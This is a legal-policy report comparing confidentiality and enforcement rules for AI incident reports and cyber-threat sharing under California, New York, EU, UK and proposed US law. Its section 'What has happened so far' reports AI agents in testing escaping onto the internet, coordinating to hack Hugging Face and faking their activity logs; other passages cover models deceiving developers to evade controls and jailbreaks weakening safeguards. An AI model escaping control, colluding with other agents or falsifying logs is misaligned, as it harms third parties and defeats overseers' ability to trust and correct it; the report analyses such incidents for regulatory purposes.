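California, New York and the European Union keep AI incident reports largely confidential from the public, but each lets officials use a report against the company that filed it. None of the three protects the company from lawsuits, as CISA 2015 does, or keeps the report out of court, as CIRCIA will. California and New York never receive reports of many security incidents, because their laws require a report on stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

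### California's SB 53

California's law, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026, according to CalMatters (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
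- Harm results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
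- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to produce this behavior do not count.

A theft of model weights is therefore not reportable in itself, even if the weights are worth billions of dollars. It does not fit the second category either, because the model does nothing when an ordinary thief copies it.

Under the enacted text, the developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, and the discovery could come months after the incident. A California Assembly committee analysis gives the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must instead tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

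Reports to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) are exempt from the state's public-records law. The exemption does not expressly cover a 24-hour warning to the police, so the developer would have to rely on the ordinary exemptions for police records. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal through which developers and members of the public file reports. The required report need only include the incident's date, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

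The office or the state's Attorney General may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity. California cannot exempt a federal agency's copy from FOIA, so that copy's confidentiality would depend on federal exemptions.

SB 53 does not limit the use of incident reports in enforcement. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights, and failing to follow that framework is a violation. A report on stolen weights could therefore be evidence that the developer violated its own framework.

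### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same four categories of incident as California's law, and likewise counts the theft of model weights only if it causes death or injury.

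A developer has 72 hours to report an incident after deciding that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has, a much shorter deadline than California's. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which had opened registration for large developers by November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The article also reports that the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law.

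New York exempts reports from its public-records law, including copies the office sends to other government bodies. That exemption binds agencies in New York, but the state can't control how Washington or California handle their records. The office has discretion to share reports with other governmental entities, and it "may consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, a weaker instruction than California's. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. A secure platform would reduce the risk of leaks but give more officials access to each report.

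New York's RAISE Act is unusually clear about how a report can lead to enforcement. The office must consider sending reports to the Attorney General, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations, but it leaves their rights under other laws unchanged. The office may also write rules requiring more information after an incident, so reports could have to reveal more than the Act now requires.

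### The EU AI Act

The EU duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model falls into this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires these providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

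The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. This definition does not mention theft of model weights, but the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show compliance, classes it as a serious cybersecurity breach and gives signatories five days to report it. The other deadlines range from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health. Signatories must report a death to the AI Office within ten days.

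A developer that has not signed the Code could argue that a theft of model weights is not a serious incident if it harms nobody. The AI Office might answer that the theft seriously harms the developer's property, even though the developer still has its copy. Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have accepted the Code's five-day deadline.

Article 78 requires authorities to keep what they receive confidential, particularly trade secrets. Members of the public can still request Commission documents under a separate EU law, which protects commercial interests unless an overriding public interest favors disclosure. This protection is less certain than that of the state exemptions. Authorities may also exchange information with each other and issue warnings.

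Article 78 does not stop the AI Office from using a report to investigate the provider that filed it. Article 55 separately requires adequate cybersecurity for the model, so a report on stolen weights may suggest a second violation. The reporting duty has applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power a year later to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

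### Has federal law displaced the state laws?

Congress has not preempted the state laws, although several proposals would. President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before Hochul first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, according to National Law Review. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 ceases to apply only "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law."

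In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would override some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would also extend CISA 2015 through fiscal 2035 (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would override state laws too (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Illinois has joined California and New York in enacting a frontier AI law with incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

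Both California and New York can let developers satisfy the state reporting duty by meeting an equivalent federal one. CIRCIA probably would not qualify, because the federal rule must be designed to address catastrophic risk from AI, and CIRCIA concerns cyber incidents generally. Even if it did qualify, New York would require a copy of each federal report.

### How the protections compare

The table shows how each law treats the report or submission itself. Under all of them, at least some of the same facts remain available from other sources.

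| Law | Lawsuits over the sharing or report | Public records | Legal privilege | Use by regulators | Use as evidence in civil suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA 2015 (lapses December 11 unless extended) | Court must dismiss, if the company meets the conditions | Exempt | Not waived by sharing with the federal government | Banned, except to inform cybersecurity rules | No specific ban |
| PCII | No immunity | Exempt | Not waived | Banned for "collateral" regulation | Direct use banned without the company's consent |
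| CIRCIA (final rule pending) | Court must dismiss for required reports; probably for voluntary ones | Exempt | Not waived | Banned, with an exception for some shared filings | Banned |
| SB 53 | No immunity | Exempt in California | No provision | Allowed | No limit |
| RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | No immunity | Exempt in New York | No provision | Allowed | No limit |
| EU AI Act | No immunity | Confidential, with possible exceptions | No provision | Allowed | No specific ban |

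The lack of immunity matters less for a required report than for a voluntary one, because a customer would struggle to win a lawsuit over a disclosure that the law compelled. The lack of a rule on privilege is also manageable, since neither state asks for a lawyer's analysis and a developer can leave it out. The larger difference is in how regulators and plaintiffs can use the reports.

### One theft, several reports

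Suppose that in March 2027 a California developer discovers that intruders have copied the weights of a model it sells only through its own interface. The developer promised in its published framework that two employees must approve any transfer of weights, but the intruders needed only one employee's account. The developer sells in Europe and has signed the Code of Practice. Assume that Congress has extended CISA 2015 and that CIRCIA's rule is not yet binding.

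The developer uses the CISA agency's web form to share the intruders' internet address, the approval flaw and a statement that they took the weights. It reports the theft to the EU's AI Office within five days. It does not have to report it to California or New York, because nobody has been hurt.

In June, a criminal group uses the stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The theft has now arguably resulted in a death, though the developer could dispute the connection. If the developer reasonably believes that the theft led to the death, it has 72 hours to tell New York. It also has 15 days to tell California, starting when it discovers the critical safety incident.

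| Fact | Voluntary submission to the CISA agency | California and New York reports | EU report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders' address | Exempt from FOIA; regulators may not use it against the developer | Not required | May appear in the account of events |
| Only one approval was needed | Same protection, as a vulnerability | Officials may use it if the developer includes it | AI Office may use it |
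| Date of the incident | Protected if needed to describe the attack | Required, and may help show that the report was late | Required, with the same risk |
| The patient's death | Protected if shared as harm from the incident | Required, because it makes the theft reportable | Required in an update |

California's Attorney General cannot use the CISA submission to prove that the developer broke its framework, because CISA 2015 binds state regulators too. But if the developer describes the same flaw in its state report, the Attorney General can use that report. The patient's family could also demand the developer's copy of the state report in a lawsuit, despite the public-records exemption. CIRCIA would keep a report to the CISA agency out of that lawsuit, but not the state or EU reports.

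State law required the developer to file its report, so the developer would have difficulty arguing that it shared the technical details voluntarily and that CISA 2015 also protects them. A better approach is to keep the required report short and send the indicators to the state's cybersecurity center in a separate message that invokes CISA 2015.

A short report can be misleading, and SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The developer need not describe every flaw in its controls, but it should not write that they worked as planned if they did not.

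The EU report is harder to keep short because, under the Code, it should cover the chain of events, the developer's response and, eventually, an analysis of the root cause. American law does not restrict what the AI Office does with this information, even if the developer gave it to the CISA agency first.

### Would stronger confidentiality produce more reports?

Before the PCII program, companies said they withheld information because they feared it would be disclosed. They have less room to refuse when a report is required, but they still have to judge whether an incident meets the reporting criteria. A developer's lawyers must decide whether a theft "results in" a death months later, or whether a model's deception shows "materially increased" risk. If the report could become evidence against the company, they have a reason to answer no, or to write as little as possible.

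The penalty may not outweigh that reason. The maximum of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. California also encourages companies to report incidents involving smaller models, but doesn't protect those that do from regulators or plaintiffs.

The argument against banning regulatory use of incident reports is that these laws exist to give officials information they can act on. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as trusting developers to manage their risks while letting government check their claims. A ban would weaken that check, because officials who learned of a broken promise from an incident report would have to prove it with other evidence. Even without a ban, the public will learn little from the reports. California's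 emergency office will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027, and New York will follow in 2028.

AI laws could adopt CIRCIA's compromise, which keeps incident reports out of court but not server logs. Developers would then have one less reason to write vague reports, but state enforcement would be somewhat harder. It could be much harder for safety incidents, because the developer may be the only one who knows what its model did.

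#### What has happened so far

California's experience suggests that its narrow criteria for which incidents must be reported have limited reporting more than weak confidentiality has. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the agents also faked parts of their activity logs. Yet Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told lawmakers in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

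That conclusion is debatable. Nobody died, but the category for deceptive models does not require an injury. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, not a test designed to make them deceive OpenAI. The state could still argue that the deception did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI itself disclosed the hack, and Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. So companies sometimes disclose serious incidents without a promise of confidentiality. But Hugging Face, a victim, could have spoken publicly, so this is weak evidence that companies would disclose incidents only the developer can see. Mission Local notes that Reuters later linked OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website.

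Voluntary disclosure also left gaps in what people learned. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate only 18 days of activity, and the two groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A regulator that received a mandatory report could have asked about the safeguards and about activity outside those 18 days.

No official appears to have published how many reports California has received. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". A low total in the state's first annual report could mean either that few incidents met the threshold or that developers did not report those that did.

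OpenAI opposed an earlier, stricter California bill but has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended expanding incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If California starts requiring reports on thefts and escapes that injure nobody, developers will have to describe many more security weaknesses to officials who can penalize them, so the dispute over confidentiality will matter much more.

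## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom treat voluntary threat sharing?

The European Union and the United Kingdom encourage companies to share threat data, but neither has a general rule like the one in CISA 2015 that requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over such sharing. Data protection law requires a company to justify sharing a user's details, and competitors that share data get no special exemption from competition law. UK law does protect some disclosures to UK intelligence and crime agencies. An American AI developer with European users may have to follow European rules even when it sends data to a US agency.

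### Sharing under NIS2

The European Union's main cybersecurity law, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (NIS2, 2022), imposes security and reporting duties on companies in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. Each member state implements the directive through its own legislation, so details differ between countries.

Article 29 of NIS2, reprinted in RGPD's *Cybersecurity information-sharing arrangements*, requires member states to let companies exchange "relevant cybersecurity information" voluntarily. Its examples include vulnerabilities, attackers' techniques, near misses and information about particular attackers. Companies outside NIS2 can take part "where relevant". An AI developer could probably describe how a distillation group operates without settling whether distillation is a cyberattack. That question matters less than in the United States, because Article 29 gives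 companies no immunity for sharing information.

Companies that NIS2 covers must tell their regulator when they join or leave a sharing arrangement. In Finland, this duty extends even to joining an industry mailing list run by the national response team, according to *Frequently asked questions* (2026) from Fimea, the Finnish medicines regulator.

Article 30 of NIS2 lets companies report voluntarily to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or, in some cases, a regulator. Companies outside NIS2 can also report threats, near misses and significant incidents, according to Prighter's *Chapter 6 (Art. 29 — 30) — Information Sharing*. An AI developer could therefore report a failed attempt to steal its model weights, which CIRCIA's voluntary reporting route may not cover.

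### Does a report increase the company's liability?

Article 23 of NIS2, which mainly covers required reports, provides that the "mere act of notification" shall not increase the reporting company's liability. Under Article 30, a voluntary report cannot create obligations the company would not otherwise have had, although authorities may still investigate crimes.

These rules are much weaker than section 1505 of CISA 2015. They don't cover messages to a competitor, and they don't protect a company from liability for weak security that its report reveals. It is also unclear whether the Article 23 rule covers voluntary reports. Article 30 requires authorities to handle them under the Article 23 "procedure", and a rule about liability is not obviously part of a procedure. Even if the rule does cover voluntary reports, a company generally cannot rely on a directive against a private claimant,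 so its defense would depend on national law.

If a customer sues because a company's report to a CSIRT included her email address, the company could argue that Article 23 forbids holding it liable for the report. The customer probably has the better argument, which is that NIS2 leaves data protection law in force. The preamble reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI* expressly requires sharing arrangements to comply with both data protection and competition law. CISA 2015, by contrast, overrides conflicting laws.

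NIS2 also has no equivalent of the American ban on using shared data to regulate. Under its preamble, member states should be able to consider separating a CSIRT's operational work from supervision where the CSIRT belongs to a regulator. This separation is optional, so a developer should find out who else will read its report.

The same preamble encourages member states to protect researchers who look for software flaws by exempting them from civil liability and adopting guidelines against prosecuting them. Neither suggestion would protect a developer that shares a customer's account details.

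### The rule for finance

Banks, insurers and other financial companies have their own rule in Article 45 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. They may exchange threat information within "trusted communities" if the arrangement protects sensitive data and respects business confidentiality, data protection law and competition policy. They must tell their regulators that they are taking part.

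DORA is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It clearly states that banks may share threat information, but it does not require courts to dismiss lawsuits over that sharing. An AI developer is not normally a financial company, but if it supplies a model to banks, their sharing arrangement may include it as a technology supplier.

### Sharing personal data under the GDPR

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an email or internet address is personal data if someone could reasonably link it to an individual. A company needs a lawful basis to share it. Suspected attackers are unlikely to consent, so the usual basis is "legitimate interests" in Article 6(1)(f). The company must have a genuine interest, the sharing must be necessary to pursue it, and the individual's interests must not outweigh it.

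Recital 49, part of the GDPR's preamble, supports this basis for threat sharing by recognizing network security as a legitimate interest when the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate". The recital names public authorities, response teams, communications providers and security firms. It doesn't mention AI developers, but that probably doesn't exclude them. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that website operators could have a legitimate interest in storing visitors' IP addresses to keep their sites working. The preamble to NIS2 also connects legitimate interests with voluntary threat sharing.

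Reports to the police are harder to justify. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that a private company cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing information with law enforcement to fight crime, because that aim is unrelated to its business. Yet recital 50 describes reporting a possible crime to the authorities as a legitimate interest. If someone steals a developer's model weights, the developer can avoid much of this difficulty by relying on its interest in protecting its own systems. That argument is weaker when a customer has used the model to attack a hospital. If lives are in danger, the developer can rely instead on the legal basis for protecting someone's vital interests.

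The company must also limit what it sends and, with some exceptions, tell people how it uses their data. If it breaks these rules, individuals can claim compensation, and regulators can impose fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

### How competition law judges an exchange

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Exchanging planned prices can be illegal even without proof of its effects. As in the United States, exchanging malware addresses carries little risk. If a broader exchange restricts competition, the companies can defend it by proving its benefits.

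The most useful precedent for a list of suspect accounts concerns credit records. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the Court of Justice considered a register through which Spanish lenders shared information about borrowers' debts. It held that such a register does not in principle restrict competition if three conditions are met:

- the market is not highly concentrated;
- the register does not reveal which lender supplied the information;
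- all lenders can use it on equal terms.

Suspect accounts resemble bad debts in that each company wants to avoid a customer who has already harmed a competitor. But only a few companies sell the most capable AI models, and an exchange open only to the Frontier Model Forum's members might fail the test of equal access. Developers could reduce the risk by having a neutral body run the exchange, hide the source of each report and admit smaller companies. An agreement to ban the reported customers would be much riskier, since competition authorities usually treat a collective boycott as a restriction by object.

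The UK's Competition Act 1998 applies a similar test. Neither system has an equivalent of the antitrust exemption in CISA 2015.

### What UK law protects

The UK has no general law on liability for threat sharing, but two statutes protect companies that give information to particular agencies. Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 allows anyone to give the intelligence agency GCHQ information to help it carry out its functions. GCHQ includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organizations deal with cyberattacks. Section 7 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 similarly allows disclosures to the National Crime Agency (NCA), which investigates serious and organized crime.

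A disclosure under either section does not breach a duty of confidence or "any other restriction" on disclosure. If a hosting company has promised never to name its customers, it can probably still tell the NCSC which customer's server is spreading malware. This may protect the company better than CISA 2015 would, because CISA leaves contractual obligations in force. But neither UK section permits a disclosure that breaks data protection law, and neither covers disclosures to another company.

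Freedom of information law also favors voluntary sharing. The public cannot use the Freedom of Information Act 2000 to request records from GCHQ or the NCA. Information held by another public body is absolutely exempt if it came from either agency. A company that reports to an ordinary regulator has to rely on other exemptions, including those for confidential information and commercial interests. The commercial interests exemption requires the regulator to weigh the public interest in disclosure.

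In 2023 the NCSC also agreed with the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, that it would seek the consent of a company dealing with a cyberattack before passing on information from that company. This assurance is useful, but it is only a statement of policy.

UK data protection law largely follows the EU's but makes some reports easier. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists network security as an example of a legitimate interest. It also creates a separate basis for sharing that is necessary to detect or prevent crime, under which a company need not weigh its reasons against the individual's interests. A developer could use this basis to report someone who opened accounts with stolen cards, but it would be less useful for reporting a real customer who only broke the terms of service. The regulator also advises companies that data protection law does not prevent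 responsible sharing to fight fraud.

The closest British equivalent to the American protection for sharing between companies is in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which protects banks and some other regulated businesses from certain claims by customers when they warn each other about economic crime. An AI developer would have to rely on ordinary defenses. For example, English defamation law may protect a developer that wrongly accuses a customer of fraud in a message to a competitor, if the warning was honest and the competitor had a legitimate interest in receiving it.

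How a company obtained its data can cause a separate legal problem. In a House of Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, a member argued that the Computer Misuse Act 1990 inadvertently criminalizes professionals who research vulnerabilities or analyze threats. The routes for sharing information with the NCSC and NCA protect the disclosure but not an earlier unauthorized search of someone else's server.

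### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

In November 2025, the UK government introduced a bill that would expand the country's cybersecurity rules, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, 2026, and the Lords were due to take up the bill again on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

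The bill mainly concerns mandatory incident reporting. Covered companies would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the NCSC. They would also have to report some incidents that endanger a system without interrupting its service. The bill sets rules for how regulators share and use information but does not appear to protect companies from lawsuits over voluntary sharing.

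The government has also begun to adapt the bill to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a statement to Parliament, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the government was considering how to identify and report near misses and learn from AI incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that an amendment followed on October 19, with detailed rules to come later. The government also planned to limit international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance, which includes the United States. A report that a developer makes in the UK could therefore still reach the US government. CISA 2015 probably would not protect the copy sent to the US, because the law does not cover sharing by foreign governments.

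### Do these regimes cover a frontier developer?

Neither NIS2 nor the current UK regime has a category for AI developers, and the closest category in both is cloud computing. The NIS2 preamble describes a cloud service as on-demand, remote access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources", which include software and applications. A developer that lets businesses send requests to its models over the internet, and adds capacity as demand rises, fits this description fairly well. The developer could object that its customers are buying answers rather than computing resources, but that objection is weaker if customers can also train or run their own versions of a model on its servers.

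| Possible category | NIS2 | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Probably, for hosted models | Probably, for hosted models |
| Online search engine | Possible, if a chatbot searches the whole web | Possible, for the same reason |
| Data center operator | Not for a center that only serves its owner | The bill would add data centers, including large ones that companies run for themselves |
| Research organization | Possible, for a lab that mainly does applied research for commercial use | No equivalent category |
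| Critical supplier | No equivalent category | The bill would let regulators designate one |

A company that only publishes model weights for others to download is harder to classify as a cloud provider. Both regimes also generally exclude small companies. An American developer without an office in Europe can still be covered if it offers a covered service there.

The UK's proposed category of critical supplier could reach further. Smith (2026) argues in an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that a developer could come within the bill if an energy company or data center uses its model. This is possible, but a regulator would have to designate the developer, and occasional use of a chatbot to draft emails is unlikely to justify designation.

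Whether an AI developer counts as a cloud provider affects which of its reports are voluntary. Under EU rules for cloud providers and similar companies, an incident is significant if it can lead to the theft of the provider's trade secrets. A developer that counts as a cloud provider would therefore probably have to report the theft of secret model weights under NIS2, in addition to any report to the EU's AI Office.

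### Sending the same accounts to three recipients

Suppose the developer that found 200 suspected distillation accounts is American and wants to send the accounts' email addresses, IP addresses and payment details to the CISA agency, Ireland's national response team and an American competitor. About 40 of the users appear to be in the EU. Assume that CISA 2015 is in force and the Stored Communications Act covers the developer.

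The GDPR may not cover all 200 accounts. It applies to a company outside the EU when the company offers services to people in the EU, so accounts operated from China may fall outside it. But if a European subsidiary runs the service, the GDPR can apply wherever the users are. The developer may also be unable to tell where an account is operated from, because distillers often use proxies. The safest course is to treat every account whose location is uncertain as European.

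| Recipient | American basis | European basis | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA agency | CISA 2015 if the data is an indicator; otherwise self-protection under the Stored Communications Act | Legitimate interests, and a ground for sending data outside the EU | A claim in Europe, which CISA 2015 cannot block |
| Irish response team | The Stored Communications Act does not restrict giving account records to a foreign body | Article 30 of NIS2 and legitimate interests | No protection under section 1505, and possible use by regulators |
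| American competitor | CISA 2015 if the data is an indicator; the Stored Communications Act allows sharing the records | Legitimate interests, and a ground for sending data outside the EU | Data protection and competition claims in Europe |

Sending the list to the CISA agency is the hardest kind of sharing to fit within the GDPR. European regulators treat it as an international transfer even though the developer is already in the United States. A competitor can join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which allows transfers to participating American companies, but a US agency cannot. The developer would probably need one of the exceptions in Article 49, such as the one for important reasons of public interest. Those exceptions suit a single list of 40 people better than a continuous automatic feed.

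Alternatively, the developer could give the list to the Irish team and ask it to warn the CISA agency. The NIS2 preamble allows response teams to exchange personal data with their counterparts abroad if they follow the GDPR's transfer rules. This route would be slower, and section 1505 would not protect the developer's report to Ireland.

Hashing the email addresses and leaving out the payment details before sharing the list with the competitor would reduce both the privacy risk and the competition risk. But the hashes would still be personal data for the competitor, because it could match them to its own customers. If one of the accounts belongs to a legitimate testing company, that company cannot sue under the GDPR, which protects only individuals, but the employee whose email address was on the list could. A European court would not have to dismiss the employee's case just because an American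 court would.

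## What changes has Congress considered for AI threats?

Members of Congress have proposed naming AI in CISA 2015, building a national database of AI flaws, and sanctioning foreign companies that distill American models. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

Three cases help show what each proposal would change: a thief copies a developer's model weights, a foreign competitor distills the model through false accounts, and a user asks the model for help with a biological weapon. Under its current definitions, CISA 2015 covers data about the theft and probably does not cover the weapon request. Whether it covers distillation is disputed.

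### Changes to CISA 2015

The main bill to amend the law is Representative Garbarino's H.R. 5079, the *Widespread Information Management for the Welfare of Infrastructure and Government Act* (WIMWIG Act) of 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee approved an amended version 25 to 0, according to the legislation tracker Plural Policy.

As introduced in September 2025, the bill would extend CISA 2015 through 2035 and add a definition of AI from a 2020 statute. Most of its AI wording concerns defenders' tools. The law already lets a company use software to remove personal information from an indicator. The bill would add that this software may use AI "developed or strictly deployed for cybersecurity purposes", and that nothing in the law rules out using such AI to share threat data.

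These clauses would mostly confirm what companies can already do, because current law does not forbid AI tools. They could also raise a small doubt about whether general-purpose models are covered. Suppose a hospital uses one such model to draft letters and to delete patients' names from indicators. The model was not developed for cybersecurity, and the hospital does not use it only for that. The hospital could argue that "strictly deployed" describes each use separately. The bill would leave the "knows" standard for removing personal information in place.

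Another clause would provide "one-time read-ins", which give selected people one-time access to classified information. H.R. 5079 as introduced offers them only to owners and operators of critical infrastructure. A version that Garbarino drafted a day later for the annual defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), adds those who own or operate "artificial intelligence". A developer could then learn which foreign group was trying to access its model weights without proving that it runs critical infrastructure. The wording is broad enough to cover any business that operates a chatbot, but officials would decide when a briefing was appropriate. The briefings would not protect any information the developer shares in return.

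H.R. 5079 would widen the definition of an indicator only slightly. It would specify that the vulnerabilities the definition covers include those affecting a technology on the White House's list of critical and emerging technologies, "such as artificial intelligence". Developers can already share a flaw in the software that runs a model, so this change would mainly reassure their lawyers. The bill would also cover methods of "compromising" a security control as well as defeating it, which could help developers share information about a jailbreak that weakens a safeguard without getting past it every time. But the safeguard must still be a security control, and a filter that only blocks biological advice may not be one.

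The bill would keep the current definition of a cybersecurity threat, including the exclusion for breaches of consumer terms. Whether distillation meets that definition would therefore remain as uncertain as it is now.

#### Naming distillation in the law

Spencer Michaels, Janet Egan and Michael Daniel proposed a more direct solution in a March 2026 commentary for CNAS. They want Congress to "explicitly authorize and protect" sharing indicators of distillation, and to name defensive techniques and procedures in the law.

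The proposal does not include statutory text, and the wording would matter. If Congress only added "distillation indicators" to the list of indicators, a company would still have to share them for a cybersecurity purpose, and a plaintiff could argue that stopping distillation is not one. The company would also have to remove any personal information it knew was not directly related to a threat, which might include every account name. Congress could avoid both problems by amending the definition of a threat.

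The second half of the proposal would probably change less, because the definition of a defensive measure already includes techniques and procedures. The difficulty for a developer is showing that a technique for catching distillers addresses a "threat", and redefining "threat" would solve that too.

### Systems for tracking AI flaws and incidents

Other bills would create places to report AI problems without changing the legal protection for the company that reports them.

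The earliest of these was the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 4230), from Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican. It would have required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to build a voluntary public database of AI security and safety incidents within a year. Its definition of a security incident included events that raise the risk of "extraction of information about the behavior or characteristics" of an AI system, which describes distillation fairly well. A safety incident was one that made harm to people, property or the environment more likely. A developer could probably have reported a case in which its model gave a user real help with a dangerous bacterium.

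NIST would have had to hide the identities of those affected unless they agreed to be named. But the bill had no FOIA exemption, no ban on regulatory use and no protection from lawsuits. A developer that reported stolen weights to the database would have had to rely on other laws for those protections. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, and it died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

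A more cautious House bill from the same year, H.R. 9720, would have had NIST add AI vulnerabilities to its existing national database but only "study the need for voluntary reporting" of incidents, according to Congress Docket's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. The House Science Committee approved it by voice vote on September 25, 2024, five days after its introduction. LegiList's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* records no later action.

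Its sponsor, Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced another bill in 2026, H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have NIST set up a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one. NIST would again only bring people together to consider a process for incidents.

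The new bill defines a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit policy" on an AI system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition does not require malice or harm. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium would qualify, whether or not the safeguard counts as a security control. However, the definition does not cover the user who wrote the prompt, and the bill would give the developer no new permission to report that person. It also contains no FOIA exemption or protection from lawsuits.

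The AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would instead require developers of models chosen by the Commerce Department to report dangerous activity within seven days, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Developers that failed to report could face penalties of up to $2 million per violation, with each further day counting as a separate violation. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* says the bill would protect reports from public disclosure and from waiver, but would let the Secretary of Commerce use them to enforce the law. This compromise is closer to those in California and New York than to CIRCIA's.

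### Responses to distillation

#### Guidance from NIST

In October 2026 Representatives Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act. Under the bill, NIST would write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would run a roundtable on using AI to defend critical infrastructure, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has an unrelated bill with the same name. He wants a $100 million pilot program to give infrastructure operators free access to frontier models, according to *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026).

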